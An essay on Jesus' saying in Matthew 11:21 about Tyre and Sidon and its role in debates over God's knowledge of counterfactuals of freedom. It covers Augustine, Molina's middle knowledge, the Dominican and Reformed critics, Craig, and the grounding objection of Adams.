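# Tyre and Sidon: Matthew 11:21 and God's knowledge of what free people would have done

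## The saying in the Gospels and Augustine's use of it

In Matthew 11:21, Jesus tells two towns in Galilee that Tyre and Sidon, pagan cities on the coast to the north, would have repented if they had seen the miracles he did in Galilee. Augustine of Hippo (354–430), the North African bishop who did much to shape Western teaching on grace, used the verse in an argument about whom God saves and why. In 1588 the Spanish Jesuit Luis de Molina cited it as evidence that God knows what free people would do in situations that never arise. Philosophers still disagree about whether there are any such facts to know.

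### The rebuke and its setting

In Matthew 11:20–24 Jesus rebukes Chorazin, Bethsaida and Capernaum, the towns where he had done most of his mighty works, because they had not repented. TIPs, a reference work for Bible translators, puts Chorazin about two miles northwest of Capernaum, and Bethsaida probably on the east bank of the Jordan, north of the lake. Matthew describes no miracle at Bethsaida, and only Mark tells of a healing there, so the Gospels leave most of these works undescribed. Bible Gateway's *Judgment on Unrepentant Cities*, a commentary on the passage, notes that none of the three towns was known for particular hostility to Jesus. They were at fault for responding so little to all they had seen.

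The cities that Jesus compares with the Galilean towns had a bad name. Bible Gateway's *ESV Reformation Study Bible* describes Tyre and Sidon as "infamous for their evil", and the prophets Isaiah and Ezekiel had both pronounced doom on Tyre. Sodom, which God destroys in Genesis, had become a byword for wickedness. A Galilean audience would have expected to hear such places condemned, but Jesus says they would have done better than his hearers. SIL, which publishes notes for Bible translators, thinks he meant to shame some of those hearers into repenting. In context, the sentence about Tyre is mainly about Chorazin, which is why some later critics of Molina read it as rhetoric.

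In Luke 10:13–15, Jesus speaks the same woes while sending out a large group of disciples, just after telling them what to do about towns that reject them. Many old manuscripts put the number of disciples at seventy-two and others at seventy, as Blue Letter Bible's *Footnotes for Luke 10* explains. Jerusalem Perspective's *The Life of Yeshua* prints the Greek texts of Matthew and Luke side by side. They differ little in the sentence about Tyre, where Luke adds that the people would have been "sitting" in sackcloth and ashes. They differ more over Sodom. Luke mentions it just before the woes, and only to say that it will fare better on the day of judgment than a town that turns the disciples away. Only Matthew says that Sodom would have survived. Although the Tyre sentence appears in two Gospels, the wording is so close that they probably draw on one tradition.

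Matthew 11:21 uses a set Greek form for conditional sentences. According to Biblearc's grammar lesson *Odds & Ends, Part 1*, this form has a past tense of the indicative in the "if" clause, the same tense in the main clause, and usually the small word *an* in the main clause. The verse has all three, with both verbs, *egenonto* ("had been done") and *metenoēsan* ("repented"), in the aorist, the ordinary Greek past tense. Boyer, in *Second Class Conditions in New Testament Greek*, counts 47 conditionals of this type in the New Testament, and some grammarians call them "contrary to fact". The form shows that Jesus treats the miracles in Tyre as something that did not happen. It can't show whether he is reporting a fact about the Tyrians or exaggerating to make a point, since a speaker can use the same form for either.

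Jesus makes three claims about the old cities, and they are worth keeping apart:

- If Tyre and Sidon had seen the mighty works, "they would have repented long ago in sackcloth and ashes."
- If Sodom had seen them, it would still be standing.
- On the day of judgment, things will be more bearable for these cities than for the towns of Galilee.

Only the claim about Tyre and Sidon is directly about how people would have responded. The claim about Sodom gives an outcome, the city's survival, and the reader has to infer the steps that lead to it, presumably that the people would have repented and that God would then have spared them. The claim about judgment is a comparative prediction with no "if." SIL takes "more bearable" to mean a less severe punishment, so God still judges Tyre. The commentary on Bible Gateway explains the leniency by saying that God judges peoples according to the chances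 they have had to respond to his truth, and Tyre had fewer.

### What the sentence about Tyre means

A counterfactual is a conditional about what would happen, or would have happened, if something were so. Strictly, the word fits only conditionals whose "if" part is false, but philosophers use it more loosely, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) notes. Counterfactuals differ from ordinary "if" sentences. Someone who knows that no miracles took place in Tyre can sensibly say "if miracles had taken place in Tyre, Tyre would have repented", but not "if miracles took place in Tyre, Tyre repented".

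If a false "if" part were enough to make that second sentence true, then "if Tyre had seen the miracles, it would have laughed at them" would also be true, and so would the same sentence with any other ending. Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, starts from how people decide whether to accept a conditional. They add the "if" part to what they already believe, adjust their other beliefs just enough to avoid contradiction, and see whether the main clause holds. He turns this into a condition for truth by using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. Among the worlds where the "if" part is true, one differs least from the actual world. The counterfactual is true if its main clause is true in that world, and false otherwise.

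Let A be "the mighty works take place in Tyre" and C be "Tyre repents". Stalnaker writes the conditional as A > C. Given A and a starting world w, a selection function f picks out the nearest world, f(A, w), in which A is true. Then A > C is true in w exactly when C is true in f(A, w). David Lewis, who developed a similar theory at about the same time, did not assume that there is always a single nearest world. On his version, A > C is true when some world with both A and C is nearer than every world with A but not C, or, trivially, when A is impossible. If there are nearest worlds in which A is true, the first condition means that Tyre repents in all of them.

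The nearest worlds are ones where Tyre keeps its people, its trade and its gods, but sees the miracles. A world in which the Tyrians had already been disciples for years is too far off to count. For the same reason, adding details to the "if" part can make the sentence false. Perhaps Tyre would have repented if it had seen the miracles, but not if it had seen them and its rulers had put the first converts to death.

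Lewis at first measured the nearness of possible worlds by their overall similarity to ours. Kit Fine objected with the case of a president who never presses the button that launches a nuclear war. A world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles is far more like ours than a world in ruins, so Lewis's test wrongly denies that pressing it would have led to war. Likewise, a world where the Tyrians ignore the miracles is more like ours than one where a great port repents in sackcloth, so the test would make Jesus' statement false whatever the Tyrians' character. Lewis replied in 1979 with a ranking. Avoiding large breaches of natural law matters most, then matching the facts exactly over as much of space and time as possible, then avoiding small breaches; rough resemblance matters little or not at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports counterexamples to the ranking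 too, so the general idea of the nearest world has held up better than any particular method of finding it.

### When the response is a free one

A counterfactual of freedom is a statement of what a particular person would freely do in a particular situation, whether or not the situation ever arises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge* gives the pattern: if person P were in situation S, P would freely perform action A. The saying about Tyre does not quite fit this pattern. Jesus speaks of cities, so we have to break his claim into claims about individual Tyrians. He also says that they would have repented, but does not say "freely". Most readers supply the word because they think compelled repentance would hardly be repentance, but much depends on what they mean by "freely".

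In the debate that Molina began, freedom means libertarian freedom. A choice is free in this sense if nothing outside or before it determines it, so that the person could have chosen otherwise in exactly the same circumstances. A miracle might strongly persuade a Tyrian merchant to repent and still leave him free, as long as he could have seen the same miracle in the same frame of mind and not repented. The main rival is compatibilist freedom, the ability to act on one's own desires even if something has settled what those desires will be. A compatibilist can say that the merchant's character and the miracle would together make it certain that he would freely repent.

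Libertarian freedom causes a difficulty for the nearest-world test. Take two worlds that match exactly until the merchant decides whether to repent. He repents in one but not in the other, and no law of nature favours either outcome. If the two worlds are equally near to the actual world, then on Lewis's account it is false that he would have repented and also false that he would not have. On Stalnaker's account the selection function must pick one world, so one of the statements is true, but the theory does not determine which. Some of Molina's modern followers accept the possible-worlds account. Others doubt it, partly because worlds are hard to compare, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

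### Augustine on judgment and withheld miracles

Late in his life, Augustine argued with Christians who believed that faith begins with us and that God's grace responds to it, though they rejected the teaching of Pelagius, a monk who had denied original sin. Infants were a hard case for them, because one baby might die just after baptism and another just before, though neither had done anything to earn a different fate. Some people proposed that God judges each child by what it would have done. He foreknew, on this view, that the unbaptised baby, had it lived, would have heard the gospel and refused it.

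Augustine, in *Of the Gift of Perseverance*, says he is almost ashamed to have to rebut this, and then rebuts it from the words about Tyre. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose God judges the dead for what they would have done if the gospel had reached them.
2. Tyre and Sidon would have repented if it had reached them with such miracles. Jesus says so.
3. Then God ought not to punish Tyre and Sidon.
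4. But he will punish them, though less than Chorazin and Bethsaida. Jesus says that too.
5. So God does not judge the dead for what they would have done.

If God does not judge people on what they would have done, foreseen unbelief cannot explain why an unbaptised infant is lost. Augustine concludes that the infant is lost through original sin alone, and that God rescues a baptised one by a grace neither deserved. He adds that if God could judge people on how they would have received the gospel, there would have been little point in preaching it.

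The argument is valid, and it works against anyone who thinks that what a person would have done decides the verdict. It seems weaker against the more modest view that people who would have repented deserve some leniency but not acquittal, because Jesus promises Tyre a lighter sentence right after saying that it would have repented. Augustine has to explain the leniency some other way, and he can do so by pointing out that the Tyrians, unlike the Galileans, never rejected miracles done in front of them.

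This leaves the question of why God would do miracles for people who would not believe them and withhold them from people who would. Augustine had earlier answered a similar question from pagans, who asked why Christ came so late in history. He replied that Christ foreknew that people in the earlier times and places would not believe him even if he raised the dead. He now admits that this cannot be said of Tyre and Sidon, because Jesus himself says they would have believed. He refers their case to predestination and to judgments of God whose reasons are hidden.

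Augustine also reports a gentler explanation from a Catholic writer of some reputation, whom he does not name. This writer thought the Tyrians would have believed and later fallen away, and that God kept the miracles from them out of mercy, because he punishes desertion more severely than never having believed. The proposal adds a second counterfactual, that they would have fallen away, which is in neither Gospel. Augustine doesn't pursue that point. He says the proposal supports his own argument, because withholding the miracles would not have spared the Tyrians anything if God punished them anyway for the desertion he foresaw. Augustine then asks why God did not let them believe and die before they could fall away, and says he does not know what answer anyone could give.

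Augustine gives his own account later in the work, which another edition titles *A Treatise on the Gift of Perseverance*. He defines predestination as God's foreknowledge and preparation of the kindnesses by which God most certainly delivers those whom he delivers. God leaves the rest, including the Tyrians, in "the mass of ruin". He foresaw that the Tyrians would believe if they saw the miracles, but did not help them because he did not will to. To explain their readiness to believe, Augustine suggests that some people have a natural gift of understanding that would move them to faith if they met with words or signs suited to their minds. This gift did not help the Tyrians, because God had not predestined them. The Jews who saw the miracles were unable to believe, and Augustine quotes the Gospel of John on their blinded eyes and hardened hearts. Their inability would not have been an obstacle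 if God had predestined them, since he could have given them sight and taken away the heart of stone.

In the same passage, Augustine allows that one might perhaps understand the words about Tyre differently, but he insists that no one comes to Christ unless God grants it. He had some reason to be cautious about the verse. He argues throughout the work that even the beginning of faith is God's gift, yet people who would have believed as soon as they saw the right signs seem able to have begun to believe on their own.

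Augustine returns to the verse in *The Enchiridion*, a handbook of Christian doctrine. He says it will become clear only at the end of time why God did the miracles before people who would not repent, and not before people who would have. But he denies that God was unjust in not willing to save the Tyrians, "though they could have been saved had He so willed it."

So Augustine accepts that the counterfactual about Tyre is true and that God knew it, but it is much harder to find libertarian freedom in his use of it. He traces the unbelief of the Galilean towns to free will in one chapter, and says in another that the Jews who saw the miracles could not have believed. He also holds that God can convert wills that are set against him, so what the Tyrians would have done did not limit what God could do with them. He writes in the *Enchiridion* that it would be "still worse" to suppose that a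 human will had kept the Almighty from doing as he pleased than to suppose that God had willed something and not performed it.

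## Molina's argument from the saying and the replies to it

Luis de Molina (1535–1600), who taught theology for many years at Évora in Portugal, thought that what the Tyrians would have done limited God in one respect, whereas Augustine thought it set no limit. If the Tyrians would freely have repented on seeing the miracles, Molina held, God knew this without having made it true. God could still have kept the miracles from them, or never created the Tyrians at all, but he could not have shown them the miracles and had them freely refuse.

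### Three kinds of divine knowledge

Molina wrote after the Council of Trent (1545–1563), which had defined Catholic teaching against the Protestant reformers. Christoph Jäger explains the difficulty that the council left in his introduction to Molina's *Göttlicher Plan und menschliche Freiheit* (2018), a German edition of part of Molina's main work. The council had declared that people turn to God freely, by consenting to his grace and cooperating with it, and that they are able to refuse. Catholics also believed that God's providence covers everything that happens and that he cannot be wrong about the future. Molina tried to reconcile these beliefs in a long book of 1588, usually called the *Concordia* ("agreement").

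Theologians already distinguished two kinds of knowledge in God, natural and free. Molina put a third between them, as Andersen explains in *Middle Knowledge in the Middle of the 17th Century* (2023). Molina was the first to publish the theory, though Pedro da Fonseca, another Jesuit, claimed to have thought of it before him.

God's natural knowledge covers every necessary truth. It includes everything that is possible, because Molina holds that whatever is possible is necessarily possible. God's free knowledge covers what actually happens in the world he has freely chosen to create. His middle knowledge covers what every free creature would do in every situation it might be in. Truths of this third kind are contingent, meaning they could have been otherwise, because the creature could have chosen differently, but God does not decide them.

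| Kind of knowledge | Its objects | Depends on God's will? | In the case of Tyre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Necessary truths, including what is possible | No | The Tyrians could repent at the miracles, and could refuse |
| Middle | Contingent truths about what free creatures would do | No | They would repent |
| Free | Contingent truths about the actual world | Yes | They never saw the miracles |

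Molinists say that God has middle knowledge "before" he decides what to create. They mean that it comes first in the order of explanation, where one thing comes before another if it helps explain the other. They do not mean that it comes earlier in time, because Molina places God outside time. God uses middle knowledge to choose which world to create, so that knowledge cannot depend on the choice.

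Later Catholic writers continued to use the example of Tyre. A handbook on the Catholic Treasury Network site describes the conversion of Tyre and Sidon as a free act that was "conditionally future", and contrasts it with Judas's betrayal of Jesus, which was future without any condition.

### The argument of disputation 49

Molina uses the saying most directly in the ninth paragraph of disputation 49, one of the numbered discussions that make up the *Concordia*. There he argues against an account of God's knowledge that goes back to Boethius, a Roman philosopher of the sixth century, and to Thomas Aquinas. On this account, God exists outside time and sees the whole of history at once, as if it were present. God knows that Peter denies Jesus because he sees Peter doing it, and seeing someone do something does not force them to do it.

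Molina objects that God knows of free acts that are not there to be seen. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. God knows for certain that the Tyrians would have repented if they had seen the miracles.
2. Their repentance would have depended on their free choice.
3. It never happened and never will.
4. Only what exists at some time is present in eternity.
5. So the repentance is not present in eternity, and God cannot know about it by seeing it there.

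Molina needs a free act that never took place but that God is certain about, and the Gospel seems to provide one. Peter's denial, one of Molina's favourite examples elsewhere, would not help here because it happened, so a follower of Boethius can say that God sees it.

A defender of Aquinas could reply to the last step by appealing to his distinction between God's vision of what exists at some time and God's understanding of what merely could exist. Perhaps the Tyrians' repentance belongs with the second. According to Travis Campbell's *Middle Knowledge: A Reformed Critique*, Francis Turretin, a Reformed theologian in seventeenth-century Geneva, similarly argued that everything is either merely possible or actually going to happen, which leaves nothing for a third kind of knowledge to cover. This does not seem to be enough, because Jesus says that the Tyrians would have repented. Someone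 who knew only that they could have repented and could have refused would not know this.

If Jesus meant his words as a statement of fact and the repentance would have been free, the argument refutes the view that God knows free acts only by seeing them. To establish middle knowledge, Molina must also show that God knows the fact about Tyre independently of his own will. In disputation 49 he still classes this knowledge as natural knowledge, and he introduces the term "middle knowledge" only in disputation 52.

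Jäger notes that Molina also discusses the Tyre example in disputations 40 and 53. In disputation 53, it is part of Molina's argument that the success of God's grace depends not only on its own nature but also on whether the human will consents. The saying fits this argument, since the same miracles that failed in Chorazin would have succeeded in Tyre. But it does not prove the point, because an opponent can suppose that God would also have given the Tyrians some further inward help.

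### Keilah, and whether Jesus is stating a fact

Molina's other favourite text was a story in 1 Samuel 23. David has rescued the town of Keilah from the Philistines, and King Saul is planning to besiege him there. David consults God through the ephod, a priest's garment with a pouch for the stones of an oracle. He asks whether Saul will come and whether the townspeople will hand David over, and God answers yes to both. David leaves, and Saul does not besiege the town. Molina takes the answers to be about what Saul and the townspeople would freely have done if David had stayed.

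In 1979 the philosopher Anthony Kenny objected to Molina's use of both texts. He argued that the ephod probably had only two sides, marked "yes" and "no", so its answers could not show whether a counterfactual was true or only a material conditional, which is true whenever its "if" part is false. Since David did not stay, the material conditional "if David stays, Saul will come" is true whatever Saul would have done. Jäger replies that the device may be crude, but the people who consulted it could still understand its answers in light of their questions. David had not yet decided whether to stay and wanted to know what would happen if he did.

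Jäger's argument is stronger than Kenny's. On Kenny's reading, "if David stays, Saul will not come" would have been just as true, and David would have had no reason to leave. A simpler objection to using Keilah as evidence is that Saul was already planning the siege, so perhaps God only told David about intentions that Saul and the townspeople already had. The saying about Tyre is better evidence for two reasons. Nobody in Tyre had any intentions about miracles they had never heard of, and Matthew's Greek marks the conditional as contrary to fact, whereas Hebrew grammar, as Jäger points out, does not separate counterfactuals from ordinary conditionals.

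Kenny thought that the saying was plainly rhetorical, and that any knowledge it attributes to God is knowledge of what the people of Tyre and Sidon were actually like. Jäger concedes that Jesus sharpens his rebuke by comparing the Galileans with two notorious pagan ports, and that Jesus may be drawing on what he knows of the Tyrians' dispositions. But Jäger thinks neither point shows that Jesus is speaking only about how things actually were, since Jesus could do both and still be claiming that the people of the two cities would have repented.

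This seems right about character, since "They were the kind of people who would have repented" is still a claim about what they would have done. It is less convincing about rhetoric. A father who tells his son that a stone would have listened better uses a counterfactual, but nobody thinks he is reporting a fact about stones. Jesus' words may not be exaggerated in this way, and the lighter judgment he then promises Tyre suggests that he meant them more seriously. Still, Molina needs the words to be literally true, and Jäger shows only that they could be literally true.

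Jäger ends his reply by arguing that Molina's main reasons for the theory were systematic. Molina thought nothing else could reconcile complete providence with libertarian freedom, though citing Scripture helped him get a hearing from the theologians of his day. On Jäger's account, a Molinist would still want the theory even if nobody could find a clear case of it in the Bible.

### Knowledge through God's own decree

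Molina's fiercest critics were Dominicans, led by Domingo Báñez (1528–1604) and his pupil Diego Álvarez. Báñez taught that God, as the cause of everything that exists, determines everything and is determined by nothing, and that no creature can act unless God effectively determines it to. Álvarez applied this to the will, arguing that God's grace does more than advise, invite or attract a person to a good act; it "physically predetermines" the will to perform it. By "physically" he meant really and effectively, rather than by persuasion. The will still determines itself, he said, but God has determined beforehand that it will, so the person acts freely, yet with no chance of doing otherwise.

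In the case of Tyre, this gives God another way of knowing the counterfactual. He knows what grace he would have given the Tyrians along with the miracles, and that such grace never fails. So he knows from his own will that they would have repented. That fact is then as certain as Molina supposed, but God's will explains it, so God does not need middle knowledge to know it.

The Jesuits asked how anyone could freely do what God had already made inevitable. Jäger classes the Dominicans as compatibilists, which is enough for someone who believes in libertarian freedom to reject their account. But Jesus does not say which kind of freedom the Tyrians had, so a Molinist might appeal instead to the tone of the passage. Jesus blames Chorazin for responding badly to works that would have moved Tyre, and the blame seems misplaced if the real difference is that God would have given Tyre a grace he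 did not give Chorazin. The Dominican can answer that the people of Chorazin refused willingly and so deserved the blame, but whether that answer succeeds again depends on what freedom is.

Reformed critics, in the tradition of John Calvin, make a similar reply. The Westminster Confession, a seventeenth-century statement of Reformed belief that Campbell quotes, affirms that God knows whatever would happen "upon all supposed conditions", but denies that he decreed anything because he foresaw that it would happen on such conditions. It therefore accepts that God has the knowledge Molina finds in the saying, but rejects Molina's view that God bases his decrees on it. A. A. Hodge, a nineteenth-century American theologian, thought such texts prove only that God understands every cause well enough to know how it would act. He wrote that even we know gunpowder would explode if we put fire to it.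 The comparison works if a person's character determines what he will choose, as the nature of gunpowder determines that it will burn, but believers in libertarian freedom deny that character determines choice in this way.

Turretin's argument about God's control is harder to dismiss. On Molina's view, God could have stopped Peter from denying Jesus by changing the circumstances, such as by letting Peter die before the arrest. Turretin objects that this would give God power over Peter's life but not over his free will. He argues that in any imagined situation one can still ask whether God would permit the act, so what a person would do in it must depend on God. A Molinist can agree that the act needs God's permission but deny that this permission explains why the person would choose it.

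Campbell concludes that the biblical texts show God knows counterfactuals but leave open whether he knows them before or after his decree. William Lane Craig, the most prominent Molinist writing today, accepts this. In a 2001 passage that Campbell quotes, Craig writes that "no amount of proof-texting can prove" that God has this knowledge logically prior to his decision to create. Craig leaves the question to philosophical theology because the biblical writers did not consider it.

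The concession fits Craig's own case for middle knowledge, which has four premises:

- If there are true counterfactuals of freedom, God knows them.
- There are some.
- God knows them either before his decree, in the order of explanation, or only after it.
- He cannot know them only after it.

The saying about Tyre could support the second premise but not the fourth. Craig defends the fourth by arguing that if God decided what free creatures would do, he would be the author of sin and they would not be free. Thomas Flint, another leading Molinist, argues indirectly, by trying to show that every alternative is worse. Neither uses Matthew 11:21 to establish the order of God's knowledge.

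In Molina's own time, the dispute involved the Inquisition as well as scholars. The printers finished 1,250 copies of the *Concordia* just before Christmas 1588, and in January the Grand Inquisitor of Portugal ordered a temporary halt to its sale. In 1597 Pope Clement VIII set up a commission in Rome to examine the charges of heresy against Molina. *Belarmino y las disputas «de auxiliis»* (Torrijos Castrillejo 2022) recounts that Robert Bellarmine, a leading Jesuit theologian who had earlier reviewed the *Concordia* for the head of his order, also wrote on middle knowledge during the controversy. Pope Paul V closed the inquiry in 1607 without condemning either side, and Catholics remain free to hold either view.

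### Why God withheld the miracles

The saying also creates a problem for Molinists. If God knew that the Tyrians would have repented on seeing the miracles, and wanted them to repent, why did he not perform the miracles there? Augustine could appeal to predestination and leave God's reasons hidden. Molinists generally want to give a fuller answer, because they hold that God wants everyone to be saved and gives everyone enough grace for it.

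Craig (1989) takes up the general form of this question in *No Other Name*. He defends the traditional belief that people can be saved only through Christ against the complaint that a loving God would not condemn those who never heard of him. His defence relies on the idea of a feasible world, a possible world that God can bring about given what free creatures would choose. There are possible worlds in which everyone freely accepts Christ, but perhaps none of them is feasible. If so, God may have had to accept that some people would be lost in order to save many others.

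That still seems hard on someone who is lost in this world but would have been saved in another. So Craig suggests that there may be no such people. Perhaps everyone who is actually lost suffers from "transworld damnation", meaning they would freely reject God's grace in every feasible world in which they exist. He answers the question of why God did not send the gospel to people who would have accepted it by saying, "There are no such persons." If there had been any, God would have made sure they heard it.

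It would be an extraordinary coincidence if everyone beyond the reach of missionaries happened to be someone who would not have believed. Craig replies in Reasonable Faith's *Doctrine of Christ (Part 51)* that it would be no coincidence, because God used his middle knowledge to decide who would live where and when. Seymour, in *A Craigian Theodicy of Hell* (2000), finds this implausible as an explanation of what God has actually done, at least when combined with Craig's strict view of who can be saved.

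The people of Tyre and Sidon look like a counterexample. Suppose a Tyrian merchant died without seeing any of the miracles and is lost, but would have repented and been saved if he had seen them. Then God could have brought about a world in which he saw them and was saved. That world is feasible, so the merchant does not suffer from transworld damnation. In the body of the article, Craig quotes Matthew 11:27 to show how Jesus understood himself but does not discuss the saying about Tyre six verses earlier.

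Craig's first aim is to show that God's goodness and the loss of some people are logically consistent, which requires only that his story could be true. The actual history of Tyre does not undermine that aim. But he also says he finds the story quite plausible as an account of the real world, and the saying counts against that claim.

He could reply that Jesus was exaggerating. That would remove the conflict, but it would also remove the first premise of Molina's argument in disputation 49, since an exaggeration about Tyre is not evidence that God knew what the Tyrians would have done. A Molinist who gives this reply has accepted the more damaging half of Kenny's objection. The saying might still illustrate middle knowledge for people who already believe in it, but it could not help to persuade anyone else.

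Another reply is that the Tyrians would have repented without coming to a lasting faith in Christ. This preserves the counterfactual, so Molina can still use it as evidence. Like the similar explanation that Augustine reported from an unnamed Catholic writer, it adds something found in neither Gospel. Craig also allows that a few people who never hear the gospel are saved by responding to what they can learn of God from nature and conscience. Perhaps the Tyrians who would have repented were among them. But he thinks such people are rare, and Jesus speaks of whole cities.

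Molinists do not have to follow Craig this far. Craig himself mentions a less ambitious answer, that people with enough grace where they are cannot complain that they would have responded better somewhere else. On this view the Tyrians could have turned to God without the miracles and freely did not, and God may have had good reasons, to do with the rest of history, for a world in which the miracles took place in Galilee. A Molinist who gives this answer can take Jesus at his word, but has to give up Craig's assurance that everyone who would accept the gospel will hear it.

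## The grounding objection of Adams and Hasker

All these answers assume there is a fact about what the Tyrians would have done. In the 1970s the American philosopher Robert Adams argued that there is no such fact if their repentance would have been free in the libertarian sense. He was replying to Alvin Plantinga, who had reinvented middle knowledge while defending belief in God against the argument from evil. Adams's reply, which became known as the grounding objection, was that nothing makes counterfactuals of freedom true, so there are no true ones for God to know.

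### What could make the statement true

Adams (1977), in *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil*, uses the story of Keilah as his example and does not discuss Tyre. He doubts that "If David stayed in Keilah, Saul would besiege the city" was ever true, because Saul would have attacked freely. The argument applies to Tyre with little change. We can ask what could make it true that a certain Tyrian merchant would freely have repented if he had seen the mighty works.

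When Jesus predicts that Peter will deny him, Peter's later denial makes the prediction true. The merchant never repented, so no event makes it true that he would have repented.

Perhaps seeing the miracles would have made the repentance of a man in Tyre necessary. Logical necessity is implausible, since people in Chorazin saw miracles and did not repent. Causal necessity is more plausible, since the miracles and the rest of his situation might together have caused him to repent, but he would then not have been free in the libertarian sense. In an earlier abstract, *Middle Knowledge*, Adams (1973) makes the same objection to the idea that God intended to cause the act if the situation arose, which is close to the Dominican answer.

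The remaining possible ground is the merchant's actual character and intentions. Even if he was honest and quick to admit a fault, these traits would not have forced him to repent. Free people sometimes act out of character, so his traits support only the claim that he would *probably* have repented. A probability was enough reason for David to leave Keilah, but Molina's God is supposed to know infallibly what would happen. Adams's opponents also have less to appeal to in the case of Tyre than in that of Keilah, because the Tyrians had no intentions about the miracles.

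Adams admits that one kind of case bothers him. If he had asked a butcher for a pound of ground beef, the butcher would surely have sold it to him, and freely. Adams can say that there would have been a minute chance of a refusal, which people ignore in ordinary talk, or that the butcher's character would have caused him to sell. Neither answer fully satisfies him, but he finds it even harder to see how character could make an act absolutely certain without causing it. Hunt (1990), in *Middle Knowledge: The "Foreknowledge Defense"*, also rejects middle knowledge, but thinks its defenders have their best chance of a successful reply if they challenge this step about character.

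The Jesuit Francisco Suárez (1548–1617), who defended middle knowledge after Molina, had already objected to weakening the claim to "probably". He thought that anyone who says the merchant would probably have repented is saying, with some hesitation, that he would have. Adams replies that "probably" describes how likely the repentance would have been, given facts that would definitely have held if the miracles had taken place. For example, "If I had tossed this weighted coin, it would probably have landed heads" can be true because of the weighting, even if there is no fact about how that toss would have landed. Some Molinists would insist that there is such a fact even for chance events. In *Hasker on Divine Knowledge*, Craig (1992) mentions Alfred Freddoso, the translator of Molina, who thinks there may be a truth about exactly where a photon would have struck a screen.

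### "Would", "would not" and "might"

Suárez also had a general argument that there must be a fact about what the merchant would have done. Either he would have repented or he would not have, so one of these statements is true and God knows which. The argument relies on the rule that either A > C or A > not-C, which philosophers call conditional excluded middle.

Adams rejects the rule for a reason he credits to Diego Álvarez, Suárez's Dominican opponent. Contradicting a conditional means denying the whole of it, and "It is not the case that he would have repented" is weaker than "he would have refused". Someone who thinks the merchant might have repented and might not have can therefore deny both of Suárez's alternatives. Lewis's theory of counterfactuals allows this, while Stalnaker's keeps the rule.

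Craig (2001), in *Middle Knowledge, Truth-Makers, and the "Grounding Objection"*, gives up the rule in general but keeps it for counterfactuals of freedom whose "if" part describes the circumstances completely, including the whole history of the world up to the choice. He asks what an agent in exactly those circumstances could do except perform the action or not perform it. The merchant would indeed have done one or the other, but it doesn't follow that there is a particular one he would have done, just as it doesn't follow that there is a particular side on which the coin would have landed. Davison (2004), in *Craig on the Grounding Objection to Middle Knowledge*, similarly says that Craig comes too close to assuming what he needs to prove.

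### A city and its citizens

The "would probably" reading fits a saying about whole cities surprisingly well. Suppose, for illustration, that Tyre had 1,000 people and that each had an independent 0.9 chance of repenting at the miracles. The expected number of penitents is 900, and the standard deviation, the typical distance from that number, is √(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 9.5. The chance of fewer than 850 repenting, which is more than five standard deviations below 900, is less than one in a million.

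So someone who knew only these chances could be nearly certain that Tyre would have repented, if that means at least 850 people repenting. They could say only that any particular citizen would probably have repented. On this reading Jesus is speaking loosely but reasonably, as people do about the butcher.

Molinists need much more than a high probability, because an infallible God cannot have even a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. Molina's God also plans history through particular people, so he needs to know which citizens would have repented. Even the most likely complete list, on which all 1,000 repent, has less than a one in 10⁴⁵ chance of being right.

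The near certainty about the city also depends on assuming that people decide independently, which is unrealistic because people who repent together in sackcloth and ashes influence one another. At the other extreme, if everyone would have followed the king, and he had a 0.9 chance of repenting, the expected number of people who repent is still 900, but the standard deviation is 300. There is then one chance in ten that nobody repents, so the claim about the city is no more certain than the claim about the king.

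It is also unclear where the 0.9 comes from, since the Tyrians never faced the choice. Jensen (2012), in *On grounding God's knowledge of the probable*, applies the demand for grounds to open theism, the view that God does not know in advance everything that free creatures will do. Adams can answer that the probability comes from a person's character, but then character must fix a fairly definite probability for a situation quite unlike any the person had been in.

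Adams's view also leaves the puzzle about the withheld miracles. Even if God knew only that the Tyrians would probably have repented, he had a reason to let them see the miracles. Adams accepts a similar point about creatures in general. He thinks it very plausible that God could have acted in a way that would probably have resulted in better-behaved creatures, and that free will therefore cannot be the whole explanation of evil.

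### The charge that the truth comes too late

Plantinga defended counterfactuals of freedom with the possible-worlds account. Under this account, the merchant would have repented if he repents in the worlds most similar to ours where he sees the miracles. Adams replies that this only restates the problem, because the relevant similarities are in things like causal laws and character, which Adams has already considered. If similarity of character settled the matter, nobody would ever have acted out of character in a situation that did not arise, but we believe that many people might have.

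Adams's second complaint is that God is supposed to consult the counterfactuals before deciding what to create, but on the possible-worlds account their truth depends on which world is actual, and that depends partly on what God decides. He considers the reply that the truth of a counterfactual might require only that the actual world belong to a certain large class of worlds, and that it might belong to that class whatever God chose.

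But one of God's options was to make no free creatures. Adams's example is the statement that moral good would outweigh moral evil over the whole of history if God made Adam and Eve. He argues that nothing would make a world without free creatures more like one where free creatures mostly choose well than one where they mostly choose badly. So such a world is not in the class, and God must already have rejected that option before the statement can be true. If God merely believed the statement beforehand, it would turn out true by good luck, whereas Molinists credit that outcome to his wisdom.

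Craig answers that the actual world also comes about in stages, in the order of explanation. The counterfactual facts about creatures are in place before God's decree, and we can rank worlds by how many of these facts they share with ours. This solves the problem of order if there are such facts. But then worlds are alike partly because they share these facts, so their likeness cannot also be what makes the counterfactuals true.

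### Accepting the facts without a further ground

Molina relied on the excellence of God's mind, which knows with certainty "what is in itself uncertain". Suárez saw that this could not work, because even a perfect mind cannot understand more about a thing than there is to understand. He proposed instead that each possible person has either the property of being someone who would freely do a certain thing in a certain situation or the property of being someone who would freely not do it. Nothing else about the person, or outside him, determines which he has. God knows what the merchant would do because he knows which property the merchant has.

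Adams calls this the "least clearly unsatisfactory" explanation. His main objection is that he has no idea what such a property would be, though he concedes that it is very hard to refute someone who claims to understand what he himself does not.

Plantinga questioned the demand for grounds. He found it much clearer that some counterfactuals of freedom could be true than that true statements must in general have grounds of this kind. He also gave the example of Curley Smith, a corrupt mayor who accepts a bribe of $35,000 and would surely also have accepted $36,000. Adams agrees, but points out that the mayor really did take a bribe, and a slightly larger offer would have done nothing to prevent it. Since the mayor's acceptance is part of what makes the statement about him true, God could not have used that statement when deciding whether to create him. The merchant did not repent at all,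 so no actual repentance helps to make the statement about him true.

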